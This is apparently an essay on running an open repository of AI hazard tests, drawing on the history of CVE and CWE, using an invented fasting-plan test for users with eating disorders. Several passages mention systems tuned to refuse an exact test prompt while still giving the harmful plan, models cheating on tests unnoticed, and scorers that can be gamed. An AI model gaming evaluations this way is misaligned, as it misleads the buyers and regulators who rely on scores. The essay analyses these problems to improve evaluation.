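# Governing an open repository of AI hazard tests: lessons from CVE and CWE

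## What CVE, CWE and an AI hazard test are

An AI hazard test checks whether an AI system behaves in a specified harmful way. It consists of a prompt or scenario and a rule for scoring the response. Developers use these tests to find problems in their systems, and buyers and regulators use the scores to compare products. Some organisations keep their tests in a repository, a public collection that they maintain and that also accepts tests from outsiders. Outsiders know about harms that staff would miss, but they also submit broken tests and duplicates.

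Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given each publicly disclosed software vulnerability an identifier and a public record. A companion catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. The people who run the two have had to decide who may add an entry, when two entries are duplicates, and what to do about an entry that turns out to be wrong. Anyone running a repository of AI hazard tests has to make the same decisions and can learn from the history of CVE and CWE. The comparison is imperfect, mostly because hazard tests produce scores and CVE records do not.

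### The parts of a hazard test

In an invented example, the fasting-plan test, a user who has mentioned an eating disorder asks for a strict fasting plan. The system fails if it supplies one.

The prompt is the text that the user sends. If the user mentions the disorder early in a conversation and asks for the plan several messages later, the test is a scenario, and it also checks whether the system takes the earlier message into account. The environment is everything else that can affect the response, such as the operator's standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use, and the setting that controls how random its replies are. A chat test needs little environment, but a test of an AI agent may need a simulated computer.

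The system under test is the model or product that receives the prompt, in a stated version and configuration. A brand name alone does not identify the system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

A scorer, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether the response passes. The scorer needs a more detailed rule than the one-line version above. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the written standard for AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons. The standard lists disordered eating under suicide and self-harm. A response may describe self-harm, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse it. It may share common knowledge, and one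 way to go beyond common knowledge is to assemble available facts into a plan of action. By that standard, an explanation of what fasting does to the body passes and a seven-day fasting schedule fails. Two careful scorers could disagree about a reply that suggests skipping late snacks and seeing a doctor.

Every test also has a hazard category, which can change the verdict. In AILuminate's specialised advice category, which includes health advice, a response passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer. In the self-harm category, a response that enables disordered eating fails even with a disclaimer. MLCommons avoids this conflict by telling its human annotators to judge each response against all the categories, whichever one the prompt came from.

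The last part is metadata, the descriptive information supplied with the test. MLCommons required its prompt suppliers to state each prompt's original language, the type of user it imitates, and whether a language model had written or translated any of it.

Writers on AI and on security use the words *flaw*, *incident*, *hazard* and *vulnerability* differently. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw, the broadest of the four, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define vulnerability in the same words as hazard, and note that security professionals use *vulnerability* for threats to software.

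CVE's definition is narrower. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and behaviour with no security impact should not count. Suppose a chatbot on the market supplies the fasting plan. The chatbot has a flaw, which is a hazard to users with eating disorders. If one of them follows the plan and falls ill, that is an incident. CVE would still reject the report, because the flaw has no security impact and so is not a vulnerability under its rules.

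A hazard test also does not measure risk, which combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be. Failing 2% of tests does not mean that a system harms 2% of its users. Ghosh and colleagues state that their categories apply to the content of responses, not to the chance of actual harm.

### CVE and the systems around it

CVE's one job is to give a vulnerability an identifier, so that a software maker, a researcher and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are discussing the same thing. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and write the records, each within an approved scope. Many are software companies covering their own products. The CVE Board approves the rules. MITRE, a US nonprofit, acts as secretariat and assigns identifiers when no other CNA covers the case.

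The other systems describe the vulnerabilities that CVE names. MITRE also maintains CWE, where each entry covers a kind of mistake that can recur in thousands of products. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns facts about an attack, such as whether the attacker must first log in, into a severity rating from 0 to 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose analysts enrich bare CVE records, which in security means adding severity scores, weakness types and standardised names for the affected products.

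CVE began in 1999, and CWE, CVSS and the product-naming scheme formally started in the mid-2000s, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). CVE therefore worked for some years without a shared severity score or a common catalogue of weaknesses. CWE drew together several earlier classifications, which Cattell and colleagues take as a reason to expect that AI researchers can also agree on categories of harm, though they have not done so yet.

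A flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, shows how the parts fit together. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported, through Meta's bug bounty programme, that anyone on the internet could run their own code on certain React servers without logging in. According to React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. By 1 December a fix was ready, and the React team began working with hosting companies to test it and protect their customers. On 3 December the team released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182.

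Meta is a numbering authority, so it wrote the record itself. CIRCL's copy of the full record, *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025), shows who contributed what. Meta had reserved the number in August, before anyone had reported the flaw, and assigned it on 2 December. Its entry contained a short description, three affected software packages with their version numbers, a CVSS score of 10.0, and the weakness type CWE-502, which covers programs that unpack untrusted data unsafely. On 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. By 6 December NVD's analysts had confirmed the weakness type and attached standardised product names, including many versions of Next.js, a popular web framework built on React. Meta's list of affected products had not mentioned Next.js, so a company searching for Next.js by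 name would have found the record only after NVD's additions.

Enrichment takes judgement, and analysts sometimes disagree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 08/01/2025* (2025) compares the ratings of one numbering authority, VulDB, with those of NVD's analysts. For CVE-2025-4496, the two agreed on seven of the eight inputs to the formula, but VulDB recorded that an attacker needs some existing access to the system, while NVD's analyst found that the attacker needs none. Both ratings came from trained people applying a published formula to a technical fact, whereas a scorer deciding whether a reply amounts to a "strict" fasting plan has much less to guide the decision.

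### Quality and comparability

A good hazard test must be valid, meaning that a failure indicates the harmful behaviour in question. If the fasting-plan prompt hints at the eating disorder so faintly that a sensible doctor would miss it, a system that answers has done nothing wrong, and the test is measuring something else. The scorer must be reliable, so that the same response gets the same verdict no matter who or what scores it. The record must also be complete enough for a stranger to rerun the test. Incomplete records are common in a related field, the reporting of AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

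Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the systems and not a change in the tests or the scoring. Comparability is easy to lose. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge exam. The scores differed because different groups had used different software to administer the exam.

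Open contribution makes quality harder to maintain because careful checking takes time and contributors dislike it. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts about a reporting form, the people who file reports wanted it short and the people who receive them wanted it thorough. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a large open collection of AI tests, faced the same conflict. Their *About the Register* concludes that only thorough checks can guarantee quality, but that requiring them for every submission creates unreasonable friction.

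The strain on comparability is less obvious because it appears even when every contributed test is excellent. Suppose a system fails 30 of 1,000 tests, a failure rate of 3%. Contributors then add 200 well-made tests about disordered eating, where the system is weak, and it fails 30 of those. Its failure rate is now 60 out of 1,200, or 5%. Anyone who compares the two rates will think the system has become more dangerous, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

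### Where a test differs from a CVE record

A CVE record describes a flaw in a named product. CVE-2025-55182, for example, covers specific versions of certain packages, and the matter is more or less closed once their users have installed the fix. The fasting-plan test names no product, so testers can run it on every chatbot on the market and again on next year's, and each run produces a separate result. This difference affects both how results are recorded and who can have authority over an entry. CVE can often make the company behind a product responsible for its record, as it did with Meta. A test has no such company, and the companies with the greatest interest in its wording are those whose systems it will be used to grade.

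CVE records are also not meant to be added up as a measure of a product's safety, because their number depends partly on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities. Hazard test results are meant to be added up. MLCommons grades a system by comparing its count of violating responses with that of a reference system. More than three times as many earns "Poor", and fewer than half as many earns "Very Good". Under any such scheme, each test added to the repository shifts the result a little. A duplicate CVE record confuses people until someone merges it with the original, but a duplicate test can count the same failure twice without anyone noticing.

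CVE exists to make vulnerabilities public. Attackers read the list too, and CISA had evidence of attacks on React servers within two days of disclosure. The record was still useful after that, because it showed the owners of those servers what to install. A hazard test, however, can lose its value once it is public. Its text may end up in a model's training data (known as contamination), or a developer may tune a system until it refuses that exact request but still supplies the plan to a user who calls it a "cleanse". MLCommons therefore keeps its official test prompts confidential. It also conceals which AI models make up its scorer, because a developer could otherwise use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that is not perfectly safe.

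Finally, model behaviour varies from run to run. React Server Components 19.1.1 has the flaw and 19.1.2 does not, however many times someone checks. Cattell and colleagues observe that AI models have no such clean division between exploited and unexploited states, and that claims about a model have to meet a statistical standard. If a chatbot supplies the fasting plan in 15% of runs, and the runs are independent, a tester who tries five times has about a 44% chance of seeing no failure. Batzner and colleagues add that the same model can respond differently depending on which company hosts it. Many systems also run only on their developer's servers, where the developer can change the version without users knowing. After that, outsiders can't reproduce the original failure.

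### The collections that exist today

AILuminate is the most developed set of hazard tests. It covers 12 categories of hazard. For each language, it has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that it has benchmarked 109 models. Anyone may join the working group that designs it, but three contracted suppliers wrote the core prompts. Ghosh and colleagues say that 10% of the practice prompts are freely available and the rest are available on request, although MLCommons' website describes the practice set as public.

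Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a repository of tests that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It grew to more than 120 sets of tests, many of them on subjects such as coding and mathematics rather than hazards. Since 8 May 2026 it has accepted new tests only as short listings that point to code in their authors' own repositories. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it and, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance.

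The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US nonprofit, comes closest to CVE in its design. It separates a *vulnerability*, meaning a recurring failure, from the *reports* that document single occurrences. *What's New in AVID* (Majumdar) announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerabilities, explaining that the field has yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is. Because AVID accepts test results as reports, its *Database* lists more than fifty consecutive reports on one model, one for each test a scanning tool ran on it.

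Every Eval Ever stores results from other people's tests in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, and by early May it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models. Its maintainers never edit a record after accepting it, but publish corrections and retractions alongside it. A test repository could adopt the same practice.

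None of these four combines openly contributed hazard tests with governance like CVE's, in which authorised organisations admit entries within published scopes and a higher body settles their disputes. Nor do the related projects. OpenEval accepts individual test items and responses from anyone, but it collects them for research on evaluation. The 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed all take reports of flaws or incidents, as does FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form they built to connect those systems. Cattell and colleagues proposed a close relative of CVE for AI, a list of "Common Flaws and Exposures" with an independent panel to judge disputed cases, but its entries would also be flaws found in a particular model, not tests.

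## Who has authority to admit tests

Someone has to decide whether the fasting-plan test enters the repository. People who can judge a test about eating disorders are unlikely to be good judges of one about nerve agents, so a small central staff would probably struggle to decide every case well. CVE had a similar problem because nobody knows every software product, so it handed most decisions to outside organisations. Each may act only within a stated area, and a higher body can step in when one refuses.

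### How CVE delegates decisions

Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the CVE Board has the highest authority. It can grant exceptions to the rules and revoke a CNA's status. MITRE, as Secretariat, brings proposed rule changes to the Board and documents any exceptions. Top-level Roots rank below the Board and supervise the main branches of the programme. Below them, each Root supervises a group of CNAs and may add rules for that group if its top-level Root agrees. A CNA of last resort takes cases that no other CNA covers or will handle. MITRE has this role and is also a top-level Root.

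Before a CNA can start work, its Root or top-level Root must approve its scope. The Secretariat makes the final decision, and the programme publishes the result. Unlike a software company, a research group usually claims any vulnerabilities it discovers, except those in products that another CNA covers. When two scopes overlap and the CNAs can't agree on who should act, the lowest body that supervises both decides.

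A CNA can also lose its authority. If it breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly, its Root must review the case, and the Board may then revoke its status. Inactive CNAs can lose their status too. Any identifiers they had reserved but never used then go back to the programme, which rejects them (CVE Board, 2026, minutes for 19 August).

CVE chooses between authorities by a right of first refusal. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a company's router. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, probably the router company itself, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the company has announced that it won't assign one, declines, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root. If the Root independently determines that a vulnerability exists, it must direct another suitable CNA or a CNA of last resort to assign an identifier, at most 72 hours after learning of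 the refusal. A company that ignores a public report can therefore delay the identifier by about six days, provided the Root learns of its silence at once.

The researcher has less protection while the flaw is still private. If the company concludes there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through CVE's dispute procedure. If the company accepts that the flaw exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one. A company also loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only from people who agree to terms that would obstruct assignment or publication.

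### What delegation bought and what it cost

By the end of March 2026 the programme had 502 CNAs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). It published 48,171 records in 2025. By mid-September 2026 it had already passed 67,000 for the year, according to Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. NIST's analysts, who enrich the records centrally, did not keep up. They enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST still had to restrict the work to high-priority vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*. Enriching a record is a different job from creating one, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a central staff would also have struggled to write all the records.

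CVE also had an advantage in recruiting because software companies had good reasons to do the work at their own expense. A company that becomes a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign identifiers to flaws in its own products and can have the identifier ready when it announces a fix.

Users complain most about uneven records. CISA conceded in a September 2026 white paper that faster reporting exposes gaps in the programme when the quality of submissions is uneven. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable software identifier. Alrich has a stake in this problem, but it is serious because a company with thousands of programs can't match them to vulnerability records by hand. It is hard to tell from outside how uneven the records are overall. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck pointed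 out that CISA could already measure much of what it proposes to measure, but that nobody shares the figures publicly.

Overlapping scopes cause less trouble when most CNAs cover only their own products. AI companies are now making overlap more common, because their models find flaws in other suppliers' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets such companies act as CNAs for six months under extra conditions. They must not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, they must contact it, and they may assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. A human must validate each finding. When the CVE Board discussed the pilot in August, it still set up a small group to look again at scope, duplicates and credit.

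Delegation also lets suppliers judge flaws in their own products, which looks like a conflict of interest. The rules sensibly limit it. If a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should accept that decision, but no equivalent rule covers a supplier's denial. A CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier anyway. The safeguards for severity ratings are weaker. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score and relies on the CNA's, so a supplier's rating of its own flaw may now be the only official one. Suppliers don't always underrate their own flaws (Meta gave the React flaw the maximum score of 10.0), but readers now have fewer ways to notice when one does.

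### Dependence on one sponsor

CVE spread its work over hundreds of organisations, but one US agency, CISA, still paid for its central operations. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the Board that its contract to run the programme was due to expire the next day and that service might be disrupted. The warning leaked almost immediately, as Board member Tod Beardsley recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). Late that night CISA took up an option to extend the contract, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), and the extension ran for 11 months. CISA later maintained that the problem was contract administration, not funding. That may well be true, but a lapse would have put the programme in difficulty either way.

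The extension left many people expecting another crisis in March 2026. At the January meeting of the CVE Board (2026), members heard that there was no funding cliff that month and that planning ran well beyond it. One member asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the Secretariat said it could not provide it. So the Board, which can revoke any CNA's status, can't read the contract its own Secretariat works under. In April Lindsey Cerkovnik, then CISA's vulnerability response chief, said contracts and funding were secure but declined to give details. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that she has since arranged to leave the agency. The programme's annual budget is not public either, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

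Congress may settle part of this question. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that would make the programme less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Several Board members had voiced the same worry about an earlier draft in January.

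Critics of the arrangement disagree about which part of it to replace. Some Board members backed a CVE Foundation, an independent body that could take over the programme. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* traces the idea to their concern about worldwide reliance on a single funder. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, goes further and proposes a successor to CVE, funded and controlled jointly by several governments, industry and philanthropy. Its catalogue would do little more than identify vulnerabilities, and national programmes would build their own services on top of it. CISA opposes private stewardship because, it says, companies have conflicts of interest and would put shareholders before national security. That objection is fair for a company but weaker for a nonprofit foundation or a group of governments.

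The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it builds on CVE identifiers, so it gives Europeans another place to look up a flaw and does less to protect the shared numbering. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also working within CVE, and told Help Net Security in 2026 that it was becoming a top-level Root. GCVE, which Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL launched in 2025, gives each participating authority its own number to include in its identifiers, so the authority can issue them without waiting for a central body. Existing CVE records carry the number zero, so CIRCL lists the React flaw as GCVE-0-2025-55182. GCVE would keep working if any one sponsor withdrew, but two authorities could more easily give the same flaw different names, which CVE exists to prevent.

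A test repository would be at least as exposed to the loss of a sponsor, since it has to pay for scoring as well as for records. It could cheaply reduce this risk by publishing its budget and main contracts, and by licensing its public tests so that another organisation could carry on with them. Rival repositories would offer poor protection, because their different tests would give the same chatbot two safety scores, which could not be matched in a table the way two names for one software flaw can.

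### How Inspect Evals gave up central review

Inspect Evals had both problems. It depended on one sponsor and received more contributions than its staff could check. In September 2025 it had more than 90 sets of tests, and its users included the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. Most of its money came from a contract with the UK institute. Arcadia Impact (2025), which then managed the collection, had asked for enough to raise its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but got enough for 1.2. It estimated that it would have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly. It appealed for $50,000 to cover the gap, and individual donors supplied it.

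Central review had not made the tests reliable by then. Users told Arcadia Impact that they did not trust some of the implementations and were running their own checks, which duplicated work. They had found tests that crashed and tests that gave wrong results without any visible error, for instance because someone had set up a tool badly or a model had cheated without anyone noticing.

In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped adding tests to its shared code base. Authors now host their own tests and register them by submitting a short file. The maintainers made the change partly because thorough checking made it harder to add tests, and partly because tests in a shared code base depend on particular versions of other software, so an update that suits one test can break another. They cited the history of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, whose collection of installation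 packages also outgrew a single code base and became an index of packages that their authors host. They did not list money as a reason, although a collection with three times the staff might have been under less pressure to change.

According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, a listing still involves some checks. Software confirms that the submitted file is in the right format, that the author's repository is public, and that the test's name isn't already taken. The file must also point to one exact version of the code. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews each new entry for malicious code, checks that the test has the necessary parts, and compares the description with what the code does. A maintainer can overrule Claude if it blocks an entry, and authors can appeal.

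None of these checks establishes that a test measures what it should. The maintainers' guidelines on validity and scoring used to be a condition of entry, but authors are now only asked to read them. Suppose someone submits a version of the fasting-plan test whose scorer passes any reply containing the words "see a doctor". A chatbot could pass by adding those words to a plan for a seven-day fast. If the author described the scorer accurately, the entry could still satisfy every mandatory check. The maintainers plan to show how well each test follows the guidelines and let users decide how much that matters.

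The listing also does not ensure that the test will remain available. Pinning the exact version prevents an author from quietly changing the code that users install, but the author can still delete the repository. When the code was in the central collection, the maintainers had their own copy.

### Three ways to admit a hazard test

A repository could have central editors decide which tests to admit, as Inspect Evals did before May. It could authorise outside organisations to admit tests for particular hazards, as CVE authorises organisations to cover particular products. Or it could list nearly everything and label each test's quality, which is the approach Inspect Evals is moving towards. The outcome for the fasting-plan test would differ under each approach.

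With central editors, one team would read the test, run it and decide whether to admit it. The team could apply the same standard to every hazard, and everyone would know who was responsible for a bad decision. But it would need a clinician to judge whether the prompt makes the eating disorder clear enough, and a comparable expert for every other subject. Arcadia Impact's experience suggests that a team of one or two people quickly falls behind, even when many of the tests are adapted from published research. Central editing works better for a collection that commissions most of its tests, as MLCommons does, because the editors then control how many arrive.

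The repository might delegate to an eating-disorder charity the authority to admit tests in which a user mentions or shows signs of such a disorder. The charity would be better able than general editors to judge how a vulnerable person might act on a borderline reply. If the user in a test were 14, a child-safety organisation might also claim the test, and a body above both would have to choose between them, much as a Root does in CVE.

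Delegation would be harder for hazard tests than it has been for CVE. A charity gets none of the commercial benefits that persuade a software company to become a CNA, so the repository would probably have to pay it. Uneven standards would also do more damage. If the self-harm authority admits mostly easy tests and the fraud authority admits mostly hard ones, chatbots will look safer on self-harm than on fraud even if they aren't. CVE's records also vary in quality, but nobody computes a safety score from them. The body supervising the authorities would therefore need to rerun a sample of each authority's tests and be willing to withdraw that authority's right to admit tests. This supervision would also cost money.

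An open register would accept the fasting-plan test within days. The test might carry labels showing that the code runs, that two scorers agreed on a sample of replies, and that no clinician has read it. This would work well for a researcher looking for ideas but not for a buyer comparing two chatbots. Each developer could report results only on the tests that suited it, and two honest testers could reach different scores because they required tests to have different labels.

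The best arrangement probably combines the three, because counting a test in an official score matters much more than listing it. CVE can assign an identifier in doubtful cases because the identifier mainly gives people a way to discuss the problem. For the same reason, a doubtful test can have an identifier and a public listing if its content is safe to publish. Counting it towards a score should require approval from an authority for that hazard. Central editors would set the common standard and act as the authority of last resort for hazards that no outside organisation covers. In the first year that might be every hazard, and the editors could hand them over one at a time as they found organisations able to take them on. None of the collections described earlier has used this combination for hazard tests, so the case for it rests on CVE's experience and the difficulties at Inspect Evals.

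### Developers and the tests their models fail

CVE gives the right of first refusal to the company whose product has the flaw, so an AI developer might ask for the same right over a test that its model fails. The developer would have a reasonable argument, because it knows its system best and may be able to show that the tester connected a tool wrongly or that the prompt was ambiguous. Given what users of Inspect Evals found, some of those complaints would be correct.

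A right of first refusal would still be a mistake, because it depends on finding the authority whose scope fits best, and the fasting-plan test fits every chatbot equally. If ten companies' systems fail it, CVE's rule wouldn't determine which company should decide. Giving all ten a veto would be worse. Suppose a system fails 50 of 1,000 proposed tests, or 5%, and its developer keeps 20 of those 50 out of the collection. Its failure rate drops to 30 of 980, about 3.1%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The rate for a rival that failed a different 50 would rise from 5% to 5.1%.

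CVE's safeguard against a supplier's refusal would also be weaker for AI tests. A Root can overrule the supplier quickly because the flaw is public and because whether an attacker can get in is largely a technical question. Whether a test's scoring rule is too strict is more a matter of opinion. If the test is in the held-back set, outsiders may never learn that a company blocked it, and the company, having read the test, could train its model to pass it.

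Developers should have a right to comment instead. The authority for the hazard could publish a proposed practice test, give every developer the same fixed period to object, and publish the objections along with its reply. As under CVE's rule, a developer that didn't respond could not delay the decision for long. For held-back tests, developers could comment on the scoring standard and on published examples without seeing the prompts. They could also propose tests, including ones their own models fail, as long as someone else decided whether to admit them. The CVE Board moved towards a similar principle for complaints about conduct in January 2026, when members stressed that anyone with a conflict of interest should stay out of the review and the decision.

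A developer has a stronger claim only when a test exploits a fault specific to its own product, such as a bug in the way its agent opens files, because publishing the test also publishes the fault. The developer should then get private notice and time to prepare a fix, as Meta did with React. That would justify delaying publication, but the developer still shouldn't decide whether the test is admitted.

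## How a contributed test is reviewed

Whoever has authority over the fasting-plan test needs a standard for deciding whether it is good enough. CVE's standard for vulnerabilities is deliberately low. A CNA should assign an identifier if it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and the CVE Program leaves each CNA to judge what is reasonable. A CNA that can't decide should still assign one. No rule requires anyone to reproduce the flaw, and in July 2026 a batch of invented vulnerabilities received identifiers.

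### The invented SQLite vulnerabilities

SQLite is a small database engine used inside a huge number of other programs. In the last week of July, new CVE records described serious memory errors in it and linked to advisories in a new GitHub repository. On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer told users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that they could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake.

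The software company JFrog published its own investigation the next day. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, concluded that 54 of the repository's 55 advisories were fabrications and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. Berger gives evidence for six SQLite cases and only the total for the rest. For those six, JFrog read the source code of the versions named, built them, and ran each advisory's sample attack under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. Two advisories placed the flaw in functions that did not yet exist in the version named. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file, and another listed a fix in a release that had left the relevant file unchanged.

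The advisories are false regardless of who wrote them, but JFrog believes an AI model did. Its direct evidence, a result from the AI-text detector GPTZero, is weak. However, the advisories also refer confidently to nonexistent functions, which is a typical language-model error.

Before anyone tested the six fabricated reports, NVD listed two of them with severity scores of 9.8 out of 10, and Red Hat briefly gave one of those a 10. MITRE, which had assigned the identifiers, appears to have rejected all six on 31 July (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*).

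Two of CVE's rules might have stopped the records earlier. One requires every record to have a public reference with information about the vulnerability, but the GitHub advisories apparently satisfied it, so the claim was used as evidence for itself. The other says a CNA should try to notify the supplier. Hipp says MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers, but MITRE may not have broken the rules, because a CNA of last resort can skip this step when the supplier is not itself a CNA. Coopersmith explains that CNAs covering other people's code mostly work on the honour system because they often lack the money or the software to verify a report.

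Simple checks would have caught much of the batch. A program that looked up each function and line number in the stated version would have exposed three of JFrog's six cases in seconds, and comparing two releases would have exposed a fourth. Running the sample attacks would have cast doubt on all six, though an attack can also fail because the tester set something up wrongly. Emailing the SQLite developers would probably have been enough too.

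A repository of hazard tests can require more than CVE does before counting a test towards a score, because test results are much easier to reproduce than software flaws. A reviewer can try the fasting-plan test on a chatbot in a minute, while checking a software flaw may require a particular router or an expensive industrial controller.

### Evidence from the contributor

AI models can write plausible hazard tests as easily as plausible advisories. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the effort needed to produce a contribution to open-source software is falling faster than the effort needed to check it. They audited 50 GitHub repositories and found none with project-wide rules on what evidence an AI-assisted contribution must include and who must verify it.

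Fifteen people then reviewed contributions with and without a standard package of evidence from the contributor. They identified the correct risk category in 37 of 38 cases with the package and in 15 of 37 without it. The result shows that people find information more reliably when it arrives in a standard form, but not that they would notice if it were false. The SQLite advisories also came with supporting material, including the attacks that didn't work.

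A repository should therefore ask for evidence it can reproduce. With the fasting-plan test, the contributor would submit the full conversation, the exact systems and settings used, and a dozen complete replies, each with a verdict and a sentence explaining it. Writing the explanations can expose mistakes even if nobody reads them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the organisers of a mathematics workshop made contributors write out full solutions to their own questions, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

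Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* allows AI-written code if a person reviews and tests it before submission. Banning AI-written tests would be hard to enforce and would exclude some good ones. The guide also requires contributors to write their own replies to human reviewers. A person who has never read the test will struggle to do that, although nothing prevents them from using AI to write the replies too.

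### Format checks and a trial run

Software can make the first checks at almost no cost. It can confirm that the fasting-plan test has a hazard category and a scoring rule, that the test mentions the eating disorder before the request, and that the scorer returns a verdict. It can also run the scorer on some fixed replies. The scorer should fail a seven-day fasting schedule, even if "see a doctor" is added at the end.

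A blank reply is harder to score. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* recommends checking what score a system would get by returning nothing. Such a system would score close to zero on most tests of ability, but it would pass the fasting-plan test because it supplies no plan. A chatbot whose connection has failed would therefore look perfectly safe. The software should record blank replies and error messages as missing results instead of passes.

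The next step is a trial run on several systems, preferably from different developers. When Inspect Evals still reviewed new tests centrally, its maintainers ran leading models on part of each test and compared the results with published ones. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that the maintainers investigated any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because the tests' original authors often hadn't published their exact settings. Their code also sometimes had bugs, so matching a published result did not prove that a test worked.

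The maintainers also read the records of individual runs to check whether a model had failed because it lacked the ability or because one of its tools had broken, and whether it had cheated. To save money, contributors often tested only 10–20% of a collection or spent at most $100. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss rare but important cases.

A newly written hazard test has no published result to match, so the reviewer has to look for suspicious patterns. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simple way to find them. Before using four statistics exams to test language models, its authors flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They checked the flagged questions by hand and found two wrong answers in the official key of a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Most of the other flagged questions were simply hard or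 depended on an image.

If six chatbots all fail the fasting-plan test, they may all be dangerous, or the scorer may be counting "try not to eat late at night" as a strict fasting plan. If all six pass, the test may be too easy, or it may be a good test of something current chatbots do well. The repository should not admit or reject the test on these results alone, so the reviewer has to read the replies.

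### Whether the test measures the stated hazard

A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. An expert has to check for this, and reviewers of large collections have often had too little time to do so.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions contributed by specialists around the world. According to Scale AI, human experts reviewed 13,000 questions, and 3,000 remained at the public release. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions against published papers. It estimated that the answers to 29% of them conflicted with the literature, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. According to The Decoder (*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*),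 reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The true error rate is uncertain, because papers conflict with each other and FutureHouse relied partly on AI to find the conflicts. In a separate check of a health-focused subset, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. None of these figures covers the exam's other subjects. Even the lowest figure is high for questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed.

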